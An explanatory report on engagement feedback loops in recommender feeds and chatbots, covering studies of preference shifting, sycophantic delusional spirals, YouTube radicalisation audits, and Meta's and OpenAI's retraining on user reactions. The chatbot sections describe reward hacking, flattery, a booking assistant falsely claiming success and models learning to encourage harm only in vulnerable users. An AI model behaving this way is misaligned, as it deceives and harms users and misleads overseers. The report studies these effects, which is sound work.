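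Recommenders differ in the same way. A short-sighted, or myopic, recommender picks whatever is most likely to engage the user now. It may change the user's tastes, but it isn't rewarded for doing so. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period is rewarded for moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in a simulation. The simulated users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so a system could get more engagement by moving them towards those tastes.

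The researchers scored each recommender on engagement. They then scored the items users chose against the tastes those users started with, and against the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
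| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, so a company that looked only at engagement would have chosen it, but its value to users, judged by their original tastes, was slightly below zero. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, though much less, so a system can change users even without an incentive to do so. The penalty largely solved the problem, but engagement was about 30% lower than for the long-term system without it.

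Carroll and colleagues designed their setting so that the system would gain reward by shifting users' tastes, and they say that not every real product is like this. They also do not treat every change of taste as bad, since people's preferences develop anyway. An assessor can still ask a developer how long a period the system adds up its rewards over. If that period is weeks or months, the system may have learned to change users in ways that no engineer intended.

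### A flattering chatbot and a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone has to reason badly to be drawn into a delusional spiral, in which a person grows more confident in a false belief over a long conversation with a chatbot. It simulated a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

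In the paper's running example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out 50% confident in each view. She begins each round by voicing one of the two views, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood. An impartial bot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic bot gives whichever reply will most increase her confidence in the view she has just voiced, and it may invent that reply. She then updates her confidence, believing the bot is impartial.

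A fact that supports the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is not (60% divided by 40%). Each reply that reports such a fact multiplies the odds she gives the falsehood by 1.5, and each reply for the truth divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she reaches 98.9% confidence after 11 more confirmations than contradictions, and 99.2% after 12. Chandra and colleagues counted a spiral as catastrophic if she reached 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds.

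Now suppose the bot may flatter but not lie. When she voices the falsehood, the bot can confirm it if at least one of its two facts supports it. The probability that both facts support the truth is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the bot can confirm the falsehood 64% of the time. An impartial bot would do so 40% of the time. With ten facts instead of two, the flattering bot could confirm the falsehood over 99% of the time.

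When the user voices the truth, the flatterer supports the falsehood only if both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. If q is her confidence in the falsehood, the overall chance of a reply that supports it is 0.64q + 0.16(1−q). This passes one half when q is about 71%, and above that level replies tend to move her further from the truth instead of back towards it. Three more confirmations than contradictions take her from 50% to 77%, so a short run of bad luck can push her past this threshold. An impartial bot has no such threshold, because its replies favour the truth 60% of the time whatever she says.

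### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of replies that were sycophantic from 0 to 100% in 10-point steps and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. When the bot could invent facts and the user did not suspect it, catastrophic spirals were very rare with no sycophancy and became more common as it increased, reaching half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. The increase was already statistically significant at 10%. A bot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every setting. The difference is due to feedback, because the sycophantic bot's replies depended on what the user said.

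Restricting the bot to true facts made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. The rate still rose with sycophancy, and at 10% sycophancy it was again significantly above the impartial baseline.

The researchers also simulated a warned user, who knew exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but had to infer from the conversation how often this one was sycophantic. Spirals were much rarer for her. When the bot could lie and 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. They declined from 60% upward, because the bot agreed so often that she could tell it was sycophantic.

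Truthful bots were more dangerous than lying ones for the warned user, probably because flattery is harder to detect when a bot selects facts than when it invents them. With a truthful bot, the rate was significantly above the baseline when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic.

The warned user's remaining risk is small in absolute terms. Her 99% confidence is well calibrated, so she can become that confident in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small increases in risk matter when a product has a billion users.

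### From simulated users to real people

These results show that a spiral can occur even when the user reasons well and the chatbot says nothing false. Spirals became rarer when the researchers removed the link between what the user said and how the bot replied, so that link is one mechanism behind them. A company therefore can't rule out the problem by showing that its chatbot's statements are accurate or by displaying a warning.

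The simulations do not show how often spirals happen to real people. Chandra and colleagues chose their settings arbitrarily from a range that seemed plausible, and say that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern. The simulated user has no friends, doctor or search engine to consult, and she never loses interest. At these settings, someone who stopped after 11 replies could not reach 99%.

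The paper makes the doubtful assumption that no one could resist a chatbot better than its ideal user. Someone who ignores most of what the chatbot says reasons less well than the ideal user but is safer. The unwarned user is also ideal only in how she updates her beliefs, because she is wrong about the chatbot from the start.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar model on people. They reasoned that if a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's guess, the user will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. They asked 557 participants to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence and received a new sequence from a chatbot.

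When the chatbot drew its sequences from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the default version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which raised people's confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. However, the discovery rate was not significantly lower when the chatbot deliberately confirmed people's guesses than when it deliberately contradicted them (8.4% against 14.1%).

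The experiment supports one link in the loop, from selected evidence to misplaced confidence, but the typical participant finished in under six minutes and had nothing at stake. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used real chat logs to estimate how much users and chatbots influenced each other, but all 19 participants had shown delusional thinking, so it can't be used to estimate how common spirals are either.

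## Measuring the loop in recommendation feeds

To calculate whether a loop grows, researchers need to measure the strength of each of its links. Most studies of real feeds measure only one, and they often seem to contradict each other because they measure different links.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, argue that researchers should stop asking whether recommender systems cause filter bubbles, because almost every study defines the term differently. One team counted how often people visited news sites that opposed their politics, while another averaged the political slant of YouTube's recommendations, so nobody can combine the results. The essay proposes measuring what users engage with, what the feed shows them, and what they think, which includes their beliefs, tastes and emotions. Three causal links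 join these into a loop:

- **From engagement to exposure:** the system learns from what users choose and shows them more of it.
- **From exposure to beliefs:** what users see changes what they think.
- **From beliefs to engagement:** users choose material that fits what they already think, which researchers call selective exposure.

The earlier example of the 15-year-old and the dieting videos treated her half of the loop as a single link, from videos shown to videos finished. Stray and colleagues split that link in two because they think a narrow feed matters only if it changes what someone thinks. That is too strict for some harms, since a teenager can lose sleep watching a feed that never changes her mind. But the split shows why a finding about one link is weak evidence about the whole loop. If the three links had strengths of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the loop gain would be their product, about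 0.08, and any change would soon fade however quickly the algorithm reacted.

| Method | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | Engagement to exposure | Scripts are more single-minded than people and have no beliefs to change |
| Browsing records of real users | What people watch and how they reach it | The records omit recommendations that people ignored |
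| Bots that replay a real user's history | Engagement to exposure, compared with the user's own choices | Earlier recommendations may already have shaped that history |
| Randomised changes to a feed | Exposure to beliefs, and sometimes to engagement | Most are short, report averages and override part of the loop |
| Simulations | Any link, over any length of time | The researchers decide how users behave |

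### Test accounts and browsing records on YouTube

In the late 2010s, critics accused YouTube of radicalising people by recommending ever more extreme videos, a pattern often called a rabbit hole. Researchers can test this with automated accounts, or sock puppets, like those in the TikTok and YouTube experiments described earlier. The set-up must ensure that only the scripted behaviour influences the results. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that one test could not affect the next, and ran the accounts on machines inside the country.

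For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 test accounts by having each one watch 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories. They then recorded each account's homepage and had the account follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

The homepages reflected this training. The top recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. But the recommendations barely became more extreme as the accounts followed them. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic made up 1.2%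 of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, then became less common.

About 36% of the accounts came across at least one of these channels. This is compatible with the 2.5% figure because even a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a one-in-three chance of at least one encounter.

These accounts had watched only one kind of politics and always accepted the next recommendation. Real people skip videos, search for others and get bored. Stray and colleagues warn that bots with such rigid habits can significantly overstate how much extreme content a system recommends.

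Browsing records avoid this problem because they come from real people. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian et al., 2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos did not become more common later in a viewing session, although they should have if recommendations were drawing people towards the far right. Most sessions gave little opportunity for such a shift, since 80% consisted of a single video. People who watched mainly far-right news on YouTube were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they brought this interest to YouTube.

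The page someone visited just before a far-right video gives a rough idea of how they found it. In 36% of cases it was another YouTube video, and in 41% it was a page outside YouTube. The share of views that came from recommendations could be higher than 36%, because another 8% came from the YouTube homepage, which also shows personalised recommendations, and because the records may list an outside site as the source when someone had several tabs open. The share could also be lower, because people can go from one video to another without using a recommendation. The records also omit recommendations that people ignored, so YouTube could have been offering a much larger number of extreme videos than people watched.

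### Separating the algorithm from the user

The test accounts suggested that the algorithm was partly responsible for one-sided viewing, while the browsing records suggested that the users were. Neither method shows what the same person would have watched without recommendations. If a test account receives very partisan videos but the user it represents would have chosen even more partisan ones, the algorithm is moderating what that user watches.

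Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, made the missing comparison. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them from the small group who watched a lot of far-right news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The others chose only from YouTube's recommendations: one took the top "up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage. The researchers then calculated

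preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

For instance, if the videos someone watched scored 0.20 and the recommended ones 0.12, the preference would be 0.08, meaning the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have recommended.

The average preference was positive for all three kinds of recommendation. It was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos and small for centrists. This is compatible with what Haroon and colleagues found, because YouTube can recommend partisan videos to partisans and still offer them something milder than they would have picked.

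The bots also helped to interpret a pattern in the older browsing records. People who had watched four far-right videos in one session went on to increase their daily viewing of such videos by about 30 seconds more than similar people who had not. It was unclear from the records whether these people had become more interested or YouTube had started recommending more of these videos. When bots copied real users through bursts of three or four far-right videos and then followed the recommendations, the videos they reached were less partisan than those the real users went on to watch, which suggests that the users' own interest drove the increase.

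In a separate experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations respond when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of the centrist's videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the bots started with 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history instead of 30, the homepage took longer to change, but the sidebar did not. An assessor who checked only the sidebar would overestimate how quickly the feed recovers.

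These results apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and said this had cut watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. The early accusations may have been fairer when critics made them, but nobody outside the company can rerun the older version to check.

A less obvious weakness of the subtraction is that the real users had watched their videos on YouTube, where recommendations were already influencing them. The method counts any effect those recommendations had already had on their tastes as preference. It can measure what the algorithm adds over the next 60 videos, but not how far the algorithm helped to form the tastes a person starts with.

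### Changing what people see

Researchers can use a form of A/B test to measure whether exposure affects beliefs. They change the feeds of randomly chosen people, then compare their beliefs with those of people whose feeds stay the same.

Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They measured affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). According to Milli and colleagues, the experiment showed no significant effect between two weeks and three months after it began.

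In their Twitter audit, described earlier, Milli and colleagues had participants rate tweets from both the ranked and the chronological feed in a mixed order, rather than assigning them to one feed. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Its political tweets also left people feeling worse about the other party (by 0.17). Participants reported this reaction moments after reading individual tweets, and it may not have lasted, so it is compatible with the absence of a lasting effect on Facebook and Instagram.

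*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in total. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while for the rest, two did.

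The slanted recommendations made liberals' viewing 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' viewing 12 points less liberal, but they barely changed participants' opinions. Most differences on a policy scale from 0 to 1 were not statistically significant. The two significant differences were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos and showed some participants steadily more extreme ones, again with little effect on opinions.

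The 12-point shift is roughly what we would expect if people picked at random from the slanted lists. A feed can therefore change what people watch without changing what they think, just by changing what it offers. If the system then treats that viewing as a sign of interest, the feed could keep narrowing without any change in beliefs. The experiment could not follow this process for long because the average session lasted 23 minutes.

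In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's real feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find political posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds for a week. Control groups kept their normal feeds. In total, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study.

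Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). The real effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimates. Piccardi and colleagues compare the estimates to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, but that rise is slow, at less than one point a year.

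Anger and sadness also changed by around 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people scrolled, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference. Likes, reposts and time spent on X did not change significantly either, so a company that tracked only engagement would have missed the effect on people's feelings.

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect, while the experiment on Facebook and Instagram did not. They argue that this is because a chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas their experiment targeted the posts most likely to polarise. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in platform and year, and Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

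### One person's choices and everyone's

Experiments like these compare individuals, but a recommender can affect a population differently from the people in it. Suppose ten shoppers each make ten purchases: eight of a personal favourite, different for every shopper, and two of the same bestseller. The bestseller accounts for 20% of all sales. If recommendations lead everyone to buy five of each instead, each shopper's purchases are more evenly spread, but the bestseller now accounts for 50% of sales.

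*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. For each purchase, a simulated customer either took a recommended item or chose independently. The researchers set the probability of taking a recommendation (the "adoption rate") and retrained the recommender every month for two simulated years.

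They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across products and close to 1 when nearly all go to a single product. Individual customers' purchases were more evenly spread on average with full adoption than with none, with a coefficient 11% to 35% lower depending on the recommender. Across the whole population, diversity fell with most recommenders, by up to 28%, which an audit that checked one account at a time would have missed. A randomised field experiment at an online retailer had already found that diversity rose for individuals but fell overall.

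Whether customers became more alike depended on the recommender. With one, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled at full adoption, but with another it fell by a third. A result for one recommender may therefore not apply to another, even with the same customers and products.

The same group's follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added music listening from Last.fm and tracked diversity monthly. After two simulated years, individual consumption was still generally more even when reliance on recommendations was higher, clearly for music but only slightly for Amazon. But individual diversity declined over the two years at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain from recommendations is illusory.

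That conclusion goes too far, because the decline was similar whatever the adoption rate, so recommendations probably do not explain most of it. The simulated users are also repetitive when they choose for themselves, because the model draws 40% of the items they consider from their own history and another 40% from what is popular with everyone. To find out what recommendations add, an assessor should compare different adoption rates at the same point in time, since tracking one group over time shows how narrow its choices become but does not identify the cause.

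A more even spread doesn't necessarily mean people are exploring, either. With one music recommender, it came mostly from people redistributing their listening among artists they already knew. The simulated shoppers also ignore prices and have no brand loyalty, so the percentages are not forecasts for a real shop.

### Weighing amplification against small average effects

Most of the evidence that feeds amplify harmful material concerns how engagement affects exposure. The scripted TikTok accounts described earlier received far more of whatever they watched, and Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets than a chronological feed did. In *Normalizing toxicity*, researchers created test profiles of young users and saw misogynistic content rise from 13% to 56% of their "For You" pages in five days. For two of the four profile types, softer material then began to replace the openly misogynistic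 videos. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, which covers 23 studies, concludes that YouTube's recommender can help lead users to such content, a conclusion that leaves open how often this happens.

Evidence that this exposure changes people is weaker. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, a systematic review, pooled seven studies and found a correlation of 0.28 between passive exposure to radical content online and radicalisation outcomes. People who already hold radical views may come across more of this content, so it is unclear how much of the correlation is due to exposure.

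The randomised experiments suggest that the average effect on attitudes is small. The chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on polarisation, the slanted video recommendations barely changed opinions, and a week of altered feeds on X changed feelings by about two points out of 100. Stray and colleagues add that selective exposure also seems weak on average. People prefer material they agree with, but they don't avoid opposing views to the same extent.

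Both cases can be right because they concern different links in the loop. Feeds clearly respond to engagement, sometimes within a few dozen videos. The evidence supports a modest short-term effect on how people feel about political opponents, at least when a feed changes how much hostile content they see, but not the claim that feeds' response to engagement radicalises users in general.

These experiments also dealt with American politics, where many people's opinions are already entrenched. None measured body image, sleep or compulsive use, so they are not evidence that a feed of dieting videos is harmless to a 15-year-old.

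### What short experiments on single users miss

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If 2% of users moved by 20 points and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.4 points. Piccardi and colleagues designed their experiment to detect average effects of about 2 points, so they would probably have missed this. To find such an effect, researchers need to identify the vulnerable group in advance and recruit enough of its members.

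Slow effects are easy to miss as well. In the earlier calculation with a loop gain of 0.9, a week of daily rounds produced only about half of the eventual effect. If each round takes a week, a week-long experiment would measure only a tenth of it. Researchers also have to let the feed respond to participants' reactions. The extension on X moved hostile posts up or down regardless of how participants reacted, so it measured how exposure affected their feelings but not whether those feelings would have changed the feed in turn.

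Other effects reach everyone, so they don't show up in the comparison. If ranking by engagement encourages creators to post angrier material, people in both groups see more of it, and the difference between the groups does not include that change. Milli and colleagues point out a similar problem with using a chronological feed as the baseline. That feed contains only posts from accounts that people chose to follow, but they may have found some of those accounts through the ranking algorithm.

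Stray and colleagues propose testing all three links with the same measures over about six months. For the dieting videos, researchers would start with software that scores how extreme each video is. They would then measure what the feed shows, how likely users are to watch a dieting video when the feed offers one, and how users feel about their bodies. They would measure likelihood instead of counting views because people who are offered fewer dieting videos will watch fewer even if their interest hasn't changed.

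Researchers could test the first link by having a browser extension play extra dieting videos in the background and recording how the recommendations change. Doing this to a real teenager's feed would be unethical, but they could use automated accounts instead. To test the second link, they could remove some dieting videos from the feeds of randomly chosen users and survey everyone before and after. They could then check whether users whose body image had improved became less likely to watch the dieting videos they were still offered. Stray and colleagues suggest that such experiments should perhaps only make a feed less extreme than it already is. That protects participants, but it prevents researchers from measuring how much harm extra exposure does.

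## Checking how users' reactions train the next version of a chatbot

A chatbot's training loop takes weeks, whereas a feed can respond to its user within minutes. One user's thumbs-up can help shape the replies that millions of other people get from the chatbot's next version. Outsiders can't test this loop with automated accounts, because they don't know which reactions a company trains on and can't repeat the training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from companies' reports and from simulations.

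One of the most detailed reports, Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model and built 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement.

### One round of the loop at Meta

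After the launch, a new version appeared about every three to six weeks. Each round had roughly the same steps:

1. Meta logs conversations and users' reactions. Software removes material that fails privacy or safety checks, then draws a varied sample in which no character accounts for more than 3% of conversations.
2. Trained annotators read some of these conversations, or chat with the characters themselves, and pick the more engaging of two replies.
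3. Engineers train reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. The main ones learn to predict which reply annotators would prefer. Others learn to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up.
4. Existing models write several replies to each of many real prompts. If the highest-scoring reply passes a threshold, it joins the examples that the next version learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely.
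5. The team compares candidate versions on benchmarks and reward-model scores, then runs an A/B test of the best one. Typically 10% of traffic goes to the new version and 10% to the current one for a week.
6. Users react to the new version, and their conversations supply the next round.

Annotators' preferences were the main reward. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality of annotators' judgements. But users still influenced the result. Their conversations supplied the prompts, their predicted reactions helped rank the example replies in step four, and their behaviour in the A/B test was the measure of success. The annotators were judging which reply was more engaging, so they did not independently check whether engagement was good for users.

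### What "engagement" meant

The A/B tests used two measures:

breadth = average, over all users, of the share of periods in which the user engaged

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

If the period is a day and engagement means sending messages, someone who sends 40 messages on two days of a seven-day test contributes 2/7 to breadth and 40 to depth. The lift is the percentage by which the new version's group exceeds the other group.

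The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch. An asterisk marks a lift whose confidence interval includes zero. The win rates show how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than its predecessor's, first on users' conversations and then on internal ones.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4%* | 3.5%* | 52% | 50% |
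| V9 | 1.7% | 1.4%* | 54% | 59% |
| V10 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| V11 | 4.5% | 18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| V12 | 0.1%* | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| V13 | 2.1% | 19.4% | 59% | 57% |
| V14 | 8.8% | 11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| V15 | 0.4%* | 5.0% | 56% | 50% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Seven versions raised each measure taken separately, but only six raised both, four of them by statistically significant amounts on both. The 8.8% and 19.4% gains came from different versions. Some of the gains also came from new features. For example, V9 introduced images on request, and V10 let characters send images without being asked.

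Depth can mislead because it leaves out everyone who did not engage. Suppose 100 people in one group send 50 messages each. A second group has 100 people who do the same, plus 20 newcomers who send 10 each. Depth is 50 in the first group but about 43 in the second, because the newcomers lower the average even though the other 100 people send just as many messages. Depth can also rise because casual users have left.

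The individual tests also reveal little about the total change, because each one compared a new version with the one in use at the time. If every version had replaced the one before and no gain had faded, the eight lifts would multiply to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Nie and colleagues report strong cumulative growth but caution that model updates were not its only cause.

### Why hearts and thumbs-up mislead

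Meta's team built models of five reactions: writing again within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It concluded that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because they invite reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. Nie and colleagues give four reasons:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
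- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The reward model can then learn that flattery earns approval, even if the user was approving of the whole conversation.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A reward model can therefore score a reply by recognising the type of chat instead of judging quality.
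- The user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the score of the latest reply.

Another Meta team did use such a signal directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would receive a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

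| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | about −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, because people often use hearts to close a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one exchange, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

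About one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so the 28% increase raised the rate only from 0.1% to 0.128%. The 9.7% increase has a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

The distortion depends on the signal. Training on hearts made the assistant say goodbye more often, whereas training on whether the user writes again would reward it for prolonging conversations. An assessor can therefore use the list of recorded signals to predict a likely distortion, then check for it. The experiment by Han and colleagues covered one round of training, so it can't show whether goodbyes would have kept increasing if the next reward model had learned from the new conversations.

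### What went wrong with V12

Training Meta's V12 raised the reward model's scores without making the characters more engaging. On users' conversations, the reward model scored V12's replies higher 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any version. On internal conversations the win rate was only 43.7%, and in the A/B test engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

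One failure is weak evidence for that limit. V11 and V14 also had win rates above 65% on users' conversations, and both raised engagement substantially. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 better, since it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for every other version.

Nie and colleagues noticed the problem because engagement fell, so a version that increased engagement through flattery would have passed the same check. They also tracked features such as response length, false refusals and a preachy tone, but their published list includes no measure of sycophancy, dependence or wellbeing. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8. They count this as an improvement, but the measure cannot distinguish warmth from flattery.

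Correcting the reward does not always stop the loop. When the team removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was imitating the style of earlier replies in the logged conversations used as prompts. A habit can therefore pass from one version to the next through the training data, even if the reward doesn't depend on it.

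### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

The flattering ChatGPT update described earlier, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, had done well with users in testing. It added the new reward based on users' ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI said that tests of the combined model, including its behaviour, also generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although others covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process.

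*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how the company chose this version. Engineers built many candidates and A/B tested a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. One stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. OpenAI chose it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users.

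Accounts of the cause differ slightly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its fuller account, described earlier, OpenAI blames the combination of changes.

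Comparing a new model only with its predecessor can miss a problem that both share. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

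The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be hard, since Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are difficult to predict from individual replies. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, after some users complained that the safer GPT-5 felt cold, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

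Users sometimes expose reward hacking. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a coding assistant that the software company Cursor retrains on users' reactions as often as every five hours. At one point the assistant avoided penalties for bad code by asking questions instead of editing. The team saw the number of edits fall and corrected the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacks are harder to hide when real users are trying to get things done. This is plausible for code, because users can see when it fails, but users who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may never complain about it.

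### When a model treats vulnerable users differently

As in experiments on feeds, an average over all users can hide harm to a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a simulation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even by 2024 standards. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval.

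In one scenario, people told a chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' harmful behaviour and gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by background notes, which described gameable users as easily convinced. The result also held when the notes did not describe them this way. In a real product, stored memory might provide similar clues.

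Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked in some scenarios and backfired in others. For instance, a booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but started talking users out of booking.

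The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce selective harm, but not that any company's chatbot has learned to cause it. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and no real people took part. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

A later study supports part of the finding. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the scenarios and trained 11 models with a different method. They measured how much more harmful the replies to gameable users were than the replies to everyone else. In one example, a validation-seeking fashion model who was considering smoking to stay thin was encouraged to do it, while a cautious new parent got suggestions for managing stress without cigarettes.

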